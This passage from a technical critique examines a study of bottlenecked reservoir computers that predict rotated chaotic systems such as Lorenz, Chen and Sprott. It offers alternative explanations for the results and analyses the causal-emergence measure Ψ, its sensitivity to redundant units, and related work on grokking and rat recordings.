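$$\dot x_1 = \sigma(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1(\rho - x_3) - x_2, \qquad \dot x_3 = x_1 x_2 - \beta x_3$$

Rajpal and Goodman used the standard Lorenz parameters, σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. From almost any starting point, the state soon settles onto the same butterfly-shaped set of states, called the attractor, and moves around it without repeating. The system is chaotic, so two nearly identical states drift apart exponentially, at an average rate called the largest Lyapunov exponent.

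The other two training systems, Rössler and Sprott B, are also chaotic and have three variables. Rajpal and Goodman held out three more systems for testing. Chen and Sprott A are chaotic, while Lissajous is a closed curve traced by three sine waves with frequencies 2, 3 and 5.

Each network received the three variables $x_t$ only in disguise:

$$y_t = R\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here R is a random 10 × 3 matrix whose columns are orthogonal and have length one, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Multiplying by R preserves distances, so the attractor keeps its shape but lies in a randomly oriented three-dimensional subspace of the ten-dimensional space. Both tests use a new R. The rotation test applies it to a system seen in training, and the harder test applies it to a held-out system.

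The simulation advances in steps of 0.001 time units, so consecutive states are almost identical and the next one can be predicted by repeating the last. Rajpal and Goodman therefore thinned out each series according to the system's own timescale. They measured how long the correlation between present and later states takes to fall to 1/e, or about 0.37, and kept only $N_\tau$ evenly spaced samples within that time. Keeping fewer samples lengthens the jump between inputs, which makes the task harder. The decay time is 0.19 for Lorenz, so $N_\tau = 10$ would keep every 19th simulated state. For the slower Sprott B, with a decay time of 1.188, it would keep about every 119th.

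### A reservoir with a narrow exit

The network is a modified reservoir computer. In standard reservoir computing, an input signal drives a large set of randomly connected recurrent units, called the reservoir. Because the units feed back into one another, their joint state depends on the signal's recent history as well as its present value. The connections between the units stay fixed, and training adjusts only a linear readout, which predicts the target as a weighted sum of the units' activity.

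Rajpal and Goodman's reservoir has 500 units, whose activities $r_t$ follow

$$r_t = (1-h)\,r_{t-1} + h\tanh\!\left(W_{\text{res}}\,r_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}}\,y_t\right)$$

The leak rate h sets how quickly old activity fades. For the method to work, the reservoir's starting state must eventually stop affecting its activity, so that the activity reflects only the signal. *The internal model principle in reservoir computing* (2026) calls this the echo state property. Rajpal and Goodman discard the first 1,000 steps of each sequence to remove the effect of the starting state.

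Ridge regression fits the readout. It chooses the weights W that make the sum

$$\sum_t \lVert W r_t - y_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large weights. If S is the table of all the reservoir states and T the table of the targets, the answer is a single formula, which Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, give in a slightly different scaling:

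$$W = T S^{\top}\left(S S^{\top} + \alpha I\right)^{-1}$$

The penalty matters because many of the 500 units behave alike. Suppose two units have almost identical activity and the target equals either of them. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the data, but so do weights of 1,000 and −999. With the second pair, even a tiny difference between the units produces a large error when the network receives a new kind of input. Ridge regression avoids the second pair because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is about two million for that pair and 0.5 for the first.

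An ordinary reservoir computer would stop here. Rajpal and Goodman insert a bottleneck of k units between the reservoir and the readout:

$$z_t = W_z r_t + b_z, \qquad \hat y_{t+1} = W_{\text{out}}\,z_t$$

Both steps are linear. Ridge regression still sets $W_{\text{out}}$, while gradient descent trains $W_z$ over 100 epochs on batches of 12 sequences, each 10,000 steps long. Because the ridge solution is a formula, gradients can pass through it, so training adjusts $W_z$ to reduce the readout's errors. *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), a follow-up to the first paper, describes the bottleneck as the only trained component.

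### What Rajpal and Goodman found

The network fitted its training data without the bottleneck, but it needed the bottleneck to generalise to new rotations and held-out systems. The loss was lowest when the bottleneck had 10 units, the same as the number of input dimensions, although activity in those units had only about three effective dimensions.

Rajpal and Goodman examined what the bottleneck encoded by comparing the first three principal components of its activity with the true latent variables. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly with each other. By this measure, the network had recovered the latent states.

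The ratio of the loss on held-out systems to the loss on new rotations of the training systems was close to 1. The two losses had a correlation of 0.336, which fell to 0.028 with task difficulty held fixed. So at a given difficulty, a network's loss on new rotations barely predicts its loss on new systems. This may be because all the networks at each difficulty did about equally well and differed only by noise. Either way, there is no evidence here that some networks found a better general solution than others and did better on both tests as a result.

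(The paper also connects generalisation with causal emergence and looks for a similar pattern in rodent recordings, but the claim about bottlenecks rests on the prediction results.)

The success itself looks solid. In the follow-up, Rajpal and Goodman trained 8,000 networks in 20 ensembles, each with 100 settings of the reservoir and four starting points for the bottleneck. Average prediction error fell steadily on training sequences, new rotations and two held-out systems, Chen and Sprott A. But all of these networks had a 10-unit bottleneck, so the follow-up doesn't show whether they needed one.

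### The bottleneck adds no new predictions

Rajpal and Goodman did not test the alternative explanations in the rest of this discussion, which are deductions from the equations of the design rather than published findings.

Apart from a constant offset, the network with a bottleneck predicts $W_{\text{out}}W_z r_t$. The product $W_{\text{out}}W_z$ is a 10 × 500 matrix, the same size as the weight matrix of a direct readout. Conversely, a 10-unit bottleneck can reproduce any direct readout $A$ if $W_z = A$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the identity matrix. The two networks can therefore make exactly the same predictions at 10 units, the width that worked best. Narrowing the bottleneck rules out some of these predictions, and widening it adds no new ones.

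The 10-unit bottleneck also does not reduce the number of weights. A direct readout has 5,000, while the two-step version has 5,100, with 5,000 in $W_z$ and 100 in $W_{\text{out}}$. Since the bottleneck does not restrict what the network can compute, any effect it has must come from how the weights are fitted.

The fitting differs in at least two ways. First, a direct readout is set exactly to the minimum of the ridge formula, whereas the bottleneck is trained from a random start and stops after 100 epochs. This may leave it well short of the best fit to the training data, and stopping early is a common way to reduce overfitting. Second, ridge regression penalises only $W_{\text{out}}$, so doubling $W_z$ and halving $W_{\text{out}}$ cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. An α that strongly restrains a direct readout can therefore have almost no effect on a bottlenecked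 one.

A fair comparison would require training the direct readout by gradient descent too, on the same sequences and for the same number of epochs, or at least retuning its penalty. Rajpal and Goodman tuned the reservoir's settings to minimise the loss on unseen rotations, then used the best settings in all experiments. If they ran that search with a bottleneck in place, the network without one used settings chosen for a different design. Because of the search, the rotation score also does not come from wholly untouched data, though the score on held-out systems does.

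### The data behind the readout

A more basic uncertainty is which sequences each readout was fitted on. If ridge regression fitted a direct readout to a single sequence, all the targets would lie in one three-dimensional slice, apart from the noise, and the readout would learn to produce outputs only in that slice. It would then fail when a new rotation put the targets in a different slice. This failure would come from a lack of variety in the training data, and fitting one readout to all 12 sequences together would fix it without a bottleneck, because four random rotations are enough to cover all ten dimensions.

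Rajpal and Goodman do not specify in the methods section which of these they did, and the paper has no link to code that would settle it. They also do not say whether the readout stays the same at test time or ridge regression fits a new one to each test sequence, though their phrases "fixed readout layer" and "zero-shot generalisation" suggest that it stays the same.

But Rajpal and Goodman also call their method a meta-learning framework, and training through a ridge solution is an established meta-learning technique. In *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (2018), the outer loop trains a network's features, while ridge regression solves each new task from that task's own examples. If Rajpal and Goodman's readout works like this, it learns from data on the new system before its test, much as a linear probe does, so the result is not zero-shot in the usual sense.

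The reported failure of the direct readout is easier to explain if the readout was frozen than if it was refitted for each test sequence. Fitting a direct readout to data from the system being predicted is ordinary reservoir computing, which forecasts chaotic systems well, so a refitted readout should have had little trouble predicting the next step.

### Why the best width might be ten

With a frozen readout, an optimum at 10 needs no explanation in terms of learned representations. A readout from k units can only produce outputs in a fixed k-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional space. A new rotation points the target in a random direction. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in ten dimensions add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/10, so a fixed slice of k dimensions captures on average

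$$\frac{k}{10}$$

of the target's variance. A three-unit bottleneck would miss 70 per cent of the variance of a randomly rotated target, even if it encoded the three latent variables perfectly. A five-unit one would miss half. Only at 10 units does this loss disappear, and beyond 10 there is nothing further to gain. That alone could put the optimum where Rajpal and Goodman found it.

The correct output rotates with the input, and a frozen readout can give different outputs only when the bottleneck's activity differs. The bottleneck must therefore encode the orientation of the data as well as the latent state. Rajpal and Goodman suggest that the network finds a general solution "in a common latent space", but if the bottleneck discarded the rotation, the frozen readout could not restore it.

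If ridge regression refits the readout for each sequence, the new readout can supply the rotation, and three units should usually be enough without noise. With noise, three fixed directions would capture only about three tenths of the signal's variance while admitting as much noise as the three best directions would. A wider bottleneck would help by giving the readout more directions to use. On either reading, 10 is not the width one would predict from the idea that a network generalises by compressing its input to its latent variables.

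Rajpal and Goodman could distinguish between these accounts by embedding the same three-variable systems in 20 dimensions. The frozen-readout argument predicts that the best width would move to 20, but it should stay the same if it is set by the number of latent variables.

### Three dimensions that were there from the start

The ten bottleneck units use only about three effective dimensions, but this is weak evidence of learned compression because the inputs within any one sequence already vary along three directions, plus noise. A bottleneck that copied the ten input coordinates would also use about three dimensions. The evidence would be stronger if the number of effective dimensions stayed near three when calculated from activity pooled across many rotations, because the pooled inputs would fill all ten dimensions.

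Recovery of the latent states faces the same difficulty. Canonical correlation analysis can choose any weighted sums of the variables, so rotating or stretching them doesn't affect the score. Without noise, the raw input is a rotated copy of the latent variables, and its first three principal components would match them perfectly before any network had processed them. Since a high score is possible without a network, the question is why the score is lower at some widths than at others.

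Even the untrained reservoir may have a low intrinsic dimension. *The internal model principle in reservoir computing* explains that, under suitable conditions, the state of a reservoir driven by a dynamical system becomes a function of that system's state. If that function is smooth, a system with three variables produces reservoir states with an intrinsic dimension of at most three, however many units the reservoir has. The activity may still span many linear dimensions. But the intrinsic dimension would be low with or without a bottleneck, so it could not explain why one network generalises and the other fails.

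### Simple extrapolation as a rival

A rule with no trained representation at all could do well on this task. It continues in a straight line from the last two inputs:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = 2y_t - y_{t-1}$$

The straight-line rule works equally well in every orientation, because rotating the inputs rotates the prediction by the same amount. It also works on any system whose path is smooth at the chosen spacing. For example, the fastest wave in the Lissajous system has frequency 5. The system's decay time is 0.348, so with $N_\tau = 10$ the wave advances by about 0.17 radians between samples. Repeating the last value then gives an error of about 17 per cent of the wave's amplitude, while the straight-line rule gives an error of about 3 per cent. The straight-line rule's squared error is less than a thousandth of the variance.

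This rule handles noise poorly, because doubling one noisy input and subtracting another multiplies the noise variance by five. A rule that averages over more past inputs would do better, and a linear readout could learn one because the reservoir retains recent inputs.

Such a rule would reproduce much of what Rajpal and Goodman report. It needs all ten output dimensions but uses about three in any one sequence, and it preserves the latent variables up to a rotation. It does about as well on new systems as on new rotations of old ones, which would be surprising if the network had learned the specific training systems. Because the spacing largely determines the rule's error, changes in difficulty would raise or lower both losses together, and the losses would be only weakly related once difficulty was held fixed.

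Rajpal and Goodman did not include extrapolation from recent steps as a baseline, so the paper doesn't show how much better the network does than extrapolation. In the follow-up, they trained networks on targets from the same sequence in scrambled order, or on targets from another sequence, and several of the later changes in the representation disappeared. This control shows that the network uses order in time but not how it does so, because scrambling the order also makes extrapolation useless.

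Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, ran a similar check on other forecasting models. They gave large pretrained models 512 points from each of 135 chaotic systems and had them predict the next 300. They compared the models with a rule that finds the past stretch most similar to the latest few points and copies whatever came after it. The rule was more accurate than every pretrained model in that comparison. The models could forecast unfamiliar systems, but this was not evidence that they had learned the dynamics.

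That test was also much harder than predicting one step. Zhang and Gilpin's forecasts covered ten Lyapunov times, with each system sampled 30 times per Lyapunov time. A Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Rajpal and Goodman predicted a single step, which for the Lorenz system at $N_\tau = 10$ is about 1/58 of a Lyapunov time.

### How unfamiliar the held-out systems are

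The held-out systems have different equations from the training systems and in some respects behave very differently. The first three columns of numbers are from Rajpal and Goodman. The last is calculated from the decay time and the Lyapunov exponent.

| System | Role | Decay time | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Fractal dimension | Average growth of a small error in one decay time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
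| Lorenz | Training | 0.190 | 0.906 | 2.06 | 19% |
| Rössler | Training | 0.921 | 0.071 | 2.01 | 7% |
| Sprott B | Training | 1.188 | 0.169 | 2.14 | 22% |
| Chen | Held out | 0.096 | about 2.03 | about 2.09 | 22% |
| Sprott A | Held out | 1.163 | about 0.014 | about 3.0 | 2% |
| Lissajous | Held out | 0.348 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The fractal dimension, a measure of how fully the attractor fills space, lies between 2.01 and 2.14 for the training systems but ranges from 1 to about 3 for the held-out ones. Chen's Lyapunov exponent is more than twice that of any training system. Success across differences this large is more impressive than success on, say, Lorenz systems with slightly different parameters.

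Chen is the system most closely related to one used in training, the Lorenz system. Llibre and Rodrigues (2015), in *On the dynamics of a system that bridges the gap*, explain that rescaling the variables and time turns the Chen system into a Lorenz system. The rescaling reverses time, so Chen's attractor does not become the familiar butterfly-shaped Lorenz attractor. With the parameters that Rajpal and Goodman used, the matching Lorenz system has σ = −1.25, ρ = 0.25 and β ≈ −0.11, which are far from the values in training.

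The six systems differ little, though, in the ways that matter most for predicting one step. Sampling each system according to its own decay time removes the large differences in speed. Small errors grow on average by at most 22 per cent over a whole decay time, and a single step covers only a fraction of that time, so chaos hardly matters over one step. All six systems therefore give the network a smooth path with a similar amount of change between samples.

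They also share the structure most relevant to the claim, since each has three latent variables observed through a random rotation. The test therefore shows at most that the network can handle a new set of three variables. Testing it on a system with five variables, or one observed through a nonlinear transformation, would show whether it can find latent variables in general.

### One step at a time

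The network cannot run on its own predictions, which Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge as a limitation. In the tests, it receives the true input at every step, so it always predicts from an accurate record of the past. In closed-loop prediction, its output would become its next input, and its errors would feed back into later predictions.

A network that had learned how a system moves should be able to continue the motion for a while, though chaos would eventually separate its path from the true one. The straight-line rule, applied to its own outputs, instead continues along the same line and leaves the attractor. The closed-loop failure is therefore expected from a network that had learned to extrapolate, but it does not prove that the network had done so, because small errors can also destabilise a network that has learned the dynamics well.

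Reservoir computers without a bottleneck can sometimes run in closed loop, even in regions of state space absent from their training data. Norton and colleagues studied systems that come to rest at one of several points, depending on where they start. The starting states that lead to the same resting point form its basin. For the Duffing system, a model of an oscillator with two resting points, they trained a 75-unit reservoir on ten trajectories from one basin. Given ten observations of a new trajectory from either basin, the reservoir predicted the correct resting point in 35 of 36 examples, although no training trajectory had reached the second point.

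The result was weaker for a pendulum that swings over three magnets, whose basins are intricately interwoven. A 2,500-unit reservoir trained on one basin predicted the correct magnet about 67 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for guessing the nearest magnet. When all the Duffing training trajectories started close to the centre, the reservoir missed the second resting point and produced a false one elsewhere.

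Norton and colleagues suspect that ridge regression may help, because it penalises large weights and so favours simple solutions. They tested new regions of the same system in the same coordinates, so their results do not contradict the failure on new rotations that Rajpal and Goodman reported. The Duffing case is also relatively easy, since its second basin is a mirror image of the first. But the results show that a direct readout from a reservoir can generalise out of distribution, at least to new regions of the same system.

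This matters for the word "necessary" in Rajpal and Goodman's abstract. They are more careful in their discussion, where they leave to future work whether a network could achieve the same generalisation without a compressed and emergent representation. Even a claim of necessity limited to this network and training procedure would have to be supported by showing that a direct readout still fails when it has the same variety of data, the same kind of training and its own tuning.

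## Does causal emergence predict generalisation?

In Rajpal and Goodman's task, even a plain copy of the input varies along about three directions, so counting dimensions cannot identify the networks that generalise. Rajpal and Goodman also measure causal emergence for this reason. They report that the bottleneck's representations become more emergent during training, and that the amount of emergence "reliably predicts" how well a network generalises.

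A measure that separated useful low-dimensional representations from useless ones would be valuable. But the measure used for causal emergence is very sensitive to how much information the units share, and differences in task difficulty could account for much of the reported relationship between causal emergence and generalisation.

### Emergence as prediction

In discussions of large AI models, "emergent" often describes abilities that appear once models reach a certain size. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) mentions a dispute over whether these abilities are real or result from how researchers score the models.

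Causal emergence is a separate idea that applies to systems of any size. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) defines it for systems whose parts change over time, such as a flock of birds. A summary of the system, such as the flock's centre, is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. The summary depends only on the present state of the parts, so it carries no information beyond what they carry together.

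This definition is hard to apply to large systems, so Rosas and colleagues also proposed a simpler test:

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \left[\, I(Y_t^1; V_{t+1}) + I(Y_t^2; V_{t+1}) + \dots + I(Y_t^N; V_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

Here $V_t$ is the summary at time t, $Y_t^i$ is the state of part i, and I is mutual information in bits, as before. The first term measures how well the summary predicts its own next value. The sum runs over all N parts and measures how well each one predicts that value by itself.

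Suppose two bits take new random values at every step but keep the same parity, so whether they match never changes. If the summary is whether they match, its current value predicts its next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Neither bit alone gives any information about that next value, since a 1 is equally likely in a matching pair and a differing one. So Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

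Rosas and colleagues use "causal" in the sense of Granger causality, in which X "causes" Y if X helps to predict Y. Calculating Ψ requires no intervention on the system, so a causally emergent representation need not be what makes a network perform well.

### Why shared information distorts Ψ

Now imagine 500 copies of one bit that never changes during a run but is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. The summary is the value of the bit, and it predicts its own future perfectly. So does every copy, and the formula subtracts the same bit of information 500 times:

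$$\Psi = 1 - 500 = -499$$

With two copies, Ψ would be −1. Rosas and colleagues prove that a summary is never emergent if a single part determines it, so neither system has an emergent summary. The 498-bit difference in Ψ comes only from the number of copies.

Emergent summaries can also have a negative Ψ. Suppose a slowly changing signal S has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.995 between one step and the next. One unit's activity is S plus noise with a variance of 9, and another's is S minus the same noise, so their average is S. If the signal and noise are Gaussian, the average carries 3.32 bits about its next value, while each unit alone carries 0.075 bits. Ψ is about 3.2 bits, so the average is clearly emergent.

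If the system instead has 250 copies of each unit, the average is still S and predicts just as well, and no unit has become more informative. But the sum over the parts is now 37.6 bits, so Ψ is about −34. Ψ is negative whenever there are more than 44 units. A positive Ψ is therefore sufficient for emergence but not necessary, and Rosas and colleagues call a negative value inconclusive.

In general, Ψ is positive only when the average part carries less than 1/N as much information about the summary's future as the summary itself does. With 500 units and a summary that carries 10 bits about its own future, the limit is 0.02 bits per unit, which corresponds to explaining about 3 per cent of the variance of a single variable. Some large systems do have a positive Ψ. Rosas and colleagues found a Ψ of about 0.58 for moving patterns on a 225-cell grid in the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation,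 and about 1.28 for wrist movements decoded from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain. A reservoir is less likely to have a positive Ψ, because the same input drives all its units and they probably share much of their information.

Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge that Ψ can be negative in systems with many parts, but argue that a higher value still indicates more emergence when comparing systems. This does not hold in general, as the copied bits show. All their reservoirs have 500 units, but how much information those units share about the summary can still vary between networks and over training.

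Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, show how much this matters. (Rajpal is one of the paper's authors.) They simulated flocks of ten birds with three levels of avoidance, the tendency to steer away from neighbours. Ψ was −1.39 for the rigid flock with no avoidance, 0.63 at an intermediate level and 0.34 at a high level. They then added back the information that all ten birds shared, which the sum had counted ten times:

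$$\Psi_A = \Psi + (N-1)\,\min_i I(Y_t^i; V_{t+1})$$

The simple correction raised Ψ to 0.66 for the rigid flock and 0.78 for the intermediate one. When Sas and colleagues also corrected for information shared by smaller groups, the rigid flock, which had ranked last by the original measure, had the highest value. In recordings of real fish, the simple correction raised Ψ from about zero to 0.98.

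The simple correction is easy to calculate for a reservoir, but it depends on the least informative unit. If one unit carries no information about the summary's future, the correction is zero, however much information the other 499 share.

### The fall and rise of Ψ during training

Rajpal and Goodman treated the reservoir units as the parts and the first three principal components of the bottleneck's activity as the summary. They calculated Ψ after every pass through the training data. Prediction error fell steadily throughout training, but Ψ fell at first and then rose to its highest value.

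They interpret the fall as memorisation and the rise as generalisation, and they connect the turning point with grokking, a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data. But the error falls steadily, without that delay. They also identify the two phases from the shape of the Ψ curve, so the curve can't be independent evidence that emergence accompanies a switch to generalisation.

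The initial fall may need no explanation in terms of memorisation. The reservoir's connections never change, so training affects Ψ only by changing which three-dimensional summary of the reservoir the bottleneck provides. Suppose the summary becomes slightly easier to predict, gaining 0.1 bits of information about its own future, while each unit gains 0.01 bits about it. Ψ then changes by

$$0.1 - 500 \times 0.01 = -4.9$$

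Measured emergence falls although the summary has improved. Its later rise means that the summary's self-prediction was improving relative to the units' total, perhaps because the summary had come to depend on combinations of units that carry little information individually. Rajpal and Goodman interpret a high Ψ this way, which is plausible, but a change in how much information the units share could produce the same curve.

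Rajpal and Goodman also compared Ψ with the information-bottleneck loss, which penalises information about the reservoir and rewards information about the next input. This loss rose and then fell, and it changed direction later than Ψ did. Trained networks with a higher Ψ tended to have a lower bottleneck loss. They take this as a sign that generalisation is associated with representations that are both compressed and emergent.

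That comparison has a technical problem. The summary is an exact linear function of the reservoir's activity, and the mutual information between a continuous quantity and an exact function of it is generally infinite. In Rajpal and Goodman's formula, this appears as division by a determinant of zero. A computer can still return a finite number because of rounding or added noise, but Rajpal and Goodman report no added noise in their methods section, so it is unclear what the compression term measured. The two quantities being compared also both reward a summary that predicts the near future, so some correlation between them is to be expected.

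### Performance or difficulty?

Ψ and prediction error were both higher on harder tasks, so across difficulty levels, more emergence went with worse prediction. If emergence predicts good generalisation, it must do so among networks given equally difficult tasks.

The main statistical test does not isolate that comparison. Rajpal and Goodman split Ψ into the summary's information about its own future and the units' total, and divided each by the corresponding value for the true latent system. They then fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each dynamical system its own baseline error:

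$$\text{loss} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{summary's information} + b_2 \times \text{units' information} + \text{baseline for the system}$$

More information in the summaries was associated with lower loss, as was more information in the individual units, when each was considered separately. When the statistical model included both, the association for individual units reversed. Among networks whose summaries predicted equally well, those with less informative units tended to have lower loss.

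This is the paper's best evidence that Ψ measures something useful, because the two signs match the plus and minus in its formula. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the networks that generalise are those whose representations are both highly predictive and widely distributed across units.

But the model has no term for task difficulty, which affects both the loss and the amount of information available. Dividing by the true system's values may remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it. The model also pools training and held-out systems, so it relates the two kinds of information to prediction error in general, not specifically to performance on unfamiliar systems.

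Sign flips are common when two explanatory variables rise and fall together, as these do. A straight-line model adds to the uncertainty because loss falls along a curve as information increases. For a single Gaussian variable, one bit of information leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, two bits leave a sixteenth and three leave a sixty-fourth. The coefficient for the units may partly be compensating for this poor fit.

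Elsewhere in the paper, Rajpal and Goodman conclude that generalisation loss depends "exclusively" on task complexity. If that were strictly true, differences in emergence among networks at the same difficulty could not predict generalisation loss. One could test this with a model that includes both emergence and difficulty and is fitted only to the held-out systems.

### Three choices in the measurement

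The summary always has three dimensions, the number of latent variables in every system. This makes networks easier to compare, but Ψ therefore can't show whether a low-dimensional representation is better than a higher-dimensional one. Principal components are also chosen for their variance, and a direction with little variance may still matter for prediction. If training changes which directions have the most variance, the summary can switch to different directions, and Ψ will change even if the bottleneck as a whole encodes the same information. Repeating the analysis with one, two, five and ten components would show how much the results depend on the number of components.

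The estimates treat all activity as Gaussian, so they capture only linear dependence. For example, if a unit's activity is the square of a signal that is symmetric around zero, it determines the signal's size exactly, but its correlation with the signal is zero, so the Gaussian estimate is zero bits. If many units carry such information, the formula subtracts too little and Ψ comes out too high, so even a positive estimate would not guarantee emergence. Most of the dependence over a single short time step may well be linear, which would limit the error, but Rajpal and Goodman do not compare their estimates with a nonlinear method.

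Finally, they divide Ψ by its absolute value after the first epoch, so every network scores either 1 or −1 at that point. This can reverse the ranking of two networks. If one goes from −100 to −60 and the other from −200 to −100, their normalised scores are −0.6 and −0.5, so the second looks more emergent although its actual Ψ is lower. If Ψ is close to zero after the first epoch, even a small change in it would produce a large change in the normalised score.

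Rajpal and Goodman describe the learned representations as "causally emergent", but a rise in Ψ from one negative value to another would not establish this. Although normalising preserves the sign of Ψ, they do not state in the text whether it ended above zero.

### Rats learning a maze

Rajpal and Goodman looked for a similar pattern in existing recordings from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. The recordings came from the medial prefrontal cortex and CA1, part of the hippocampus. For each session, they trained a small network with a linear bottleneck to predict the rat's next position and velocity from the firing rates in one of these areas, and calculated Ψ for the bottleneck.

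In both areas, Ψ fell over the early sessions and rose over the later ones. Rajpal and Goodman fitted a quadratic curve for each rat and found that Ψ had a more pronounced U-shape than the decoder's error and reached its minimum earlier.

The decoder's error also rose in the final sessions, after Ψ had begun to rise, whereas in the reservoir experiment Ψ rose while error was falling. The rat data are therefore hard to interpret as a second case of emergence improving prediction. The rats may well have been performing better by then, but the decoder's error measures how well an artificial network decodes position and velocity from the recorded neurons, not how well the rats had learned the rule.

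Electrodes often pick up different numbers of neurons from one session to the next. Because Ψ subtracts a term for each neuron, a session with more neurons could have a lower Ψ for that reason alone. Rajpal and Goodman describe no adjustment for this.

They write that carefully designed experiments are still needed to link emergence to generalisation in the brain. The rat data show a similar curve in a very different system, but they cannot establish this link because the rats learned one rule in one maze and nobody tested them in an unfamiliar one.

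### Evolved reservoirs

*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (Tolle, Luppi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that Ψ is related to performance. The study used reservoirs of 100 units to forecast the Lorenz system and five other chaotic systems. Each reservoir took its own predictions as input for 1,000 steps, which is much harder than predicting a single step. The study used the forecast as the summary when calculating Ψ.

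Tolle and colleagues tuned the reservoirs' settings with an evolutionary algorithm. In each round they compared two reservoirs and replaced some of the loser's settings with the winner's, along with some random changes. When they selected for low error over 3,000 generations, Ψ rose. When they selected for high Ψ instead, error fell, apart from occasional brief spikes. Both parts of the formula contributed to the rise in Ψ under selection for low error, because the forecasts became better predictors of later forecasts and the individual units became worse predictors of them.

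They also sampled 4,000 reservoirs with random settings. When a forecast had a positive Ψ, its median probability of success exceeded 0.8 in every system. Forecasts without a positive Ψ usually failed in four of the six systems, but they often succeeded in Lorenz and Sprott A, so a positive Ψ was not necessary there. The reservoirs had no separate bottleneck layer, so emergence in this sense does not require one.

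Selecting for Ψ improved the forecasts, which is stronger evidence than a correlation among finished networks. But changing a reservoir's settings also changes many other things, and Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that they may have optimised a hidden variable that affects both emergence and performance. They also found no consistent relationship between a system's complexity and how closely success depended on emergence, so their results don't support a general rule that harder tasks need more emergence.

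Most of these tests used the system for which the reservoir had evolved. In the most direct test of whether selecting for emergence helps on unfamiliar systems, Tolle and colleagues took the best settings evolved for one system and evaluated them on three others. Selecting for emergence gave better results than selecting for performance in some cases but not in others.

### Synergy before grokking

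Rajpal and Goodman also cite Clauw and colleagues, who studied a small network learning to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 97. The network trained on 40 per cent of the data. Clauw and colleagues sorted its 250 hidden units into ten groups with similar activity and calculated the O-information of combinations of groups:

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\right]$$

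H is entropy (uncertainty in bits), Z is the set of all n variables, and $Z_{-j}$ is that set without variable j. A positive Ω means that redundancy, or shared information, dominates, as with three copies of a random bit, where Ω = 1. A negative Ω means that synergy dominates, because the variables give more information together than separately. For example, two random bits and a third that records whether they match give Ω = −1.

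The O-information describes how units relate to one another across inputs. Unlike Ψ, it involves no summary and no prediction of the future. The two studies therefore measure different things, although both concern cases where the whole provides more information than its parts.

The timing of the results also differs. In the most typical case of grokking that Clauw and colleagues studied, synergy rose, fell and rose again before test accuracy improved, then fell as accuracy improved and redundancy rose. Rajpal and Goodman's Ψ, which penalises redundancy, rises in the phase they call generalisation. These results may be reconcilable, since the measures and tasks are so different, but the earlier study does not replicate the later one.

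Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy may predict whether a network will grok. Networks trained with too strong a penalty on large weights had less synergy and never grokked. They also trained only the most synergistic units, with all the others set to zero, and in one setting these grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. But the difference between these units and the remaining ones was not large, and they call the finding preliminary.

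Measures that aren't based on emergence can also give an early signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes some that rise gradually before accuracy jumps. Researchers construct these by working out how the finished network does the addition, then looking for that method at earlier stages of training. The advantage of the O-information is that researchers can use it without first understanding the method.

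### Does Ψ add anything to prediction and dimension?

In principle, causal emergence does predict generalisation. In *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues (2024) constructed strings of bits with two predictable features: the parity of all the bits except the last, and the value of the last bit. Each feature stayed the same from one step to the next with 99 per cent probability, so it carried about 0.92 bits of information about its next value. A single bit was enough to represent either feature.

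The two features are equally predictive and equally low-dimensional, but only the parity is emergent. A network trained to maximise Ψ learned the parity and not the last bit. When McSharry and colleagues removed the penalty on the parts' information and trained only for prediction, the network learned the last bit and not the parity. Ψ can therefore distinguish representations that predictiveness and dimensionality cannot, and maximising Ψ can help a network learn structure it would otherwise miss.

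A representation made up of half emergent features and half the ordinary hidden state of a recurrent network carried more information about the system's next state than a representation of the same size made up of either alone. This suggests that emergent features are a useful addition to ordinary ones, but not that they are better.

An emergent feature is also no more likely to survive a change in the data, because the formula for Ψ gives no extra weight to features that do. If the last bit still persisted in a new environment but the parity did not, the network that had maximised Ψ would have kept the wrong feature.

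Two studies of intensive-care records examine the stability of emergence directly. *Perceived vs. True Emergence* distinguishes a positive Ψ on data like the training data from one that persists on data from elsewhere. Its companion, *Causal Emergent Representation Learning Under Distribution Shift in Critical Care Time Series*, reports that emergence persisted when models were trained on either of two large datasets and tested on the other. That is encouraging, but persistent emergence does not guarantee accurate prediction. A summary could keep predicting its own future in a new hospital while becoming less useful for predicting what happens to patients.

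For Rajpal and Goodman's networks, the main evidence that Ψ adds something is the sign flip in the mixed-effects model, which is suggestive but open to the objections about difficulty and curvature. A better test would be to train many networks at one level of difficulty and predict their error on held-out systems from two measurements: the summary's information about the next input and its participation ratio. If adding a version of Ψ corrected for shared information made those predictions more accurate for networks left out of the fit, it would show that emergence helps predict generalisation beyond what those two measurements can.

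## Does compression cause the switch from memorising to generalising?

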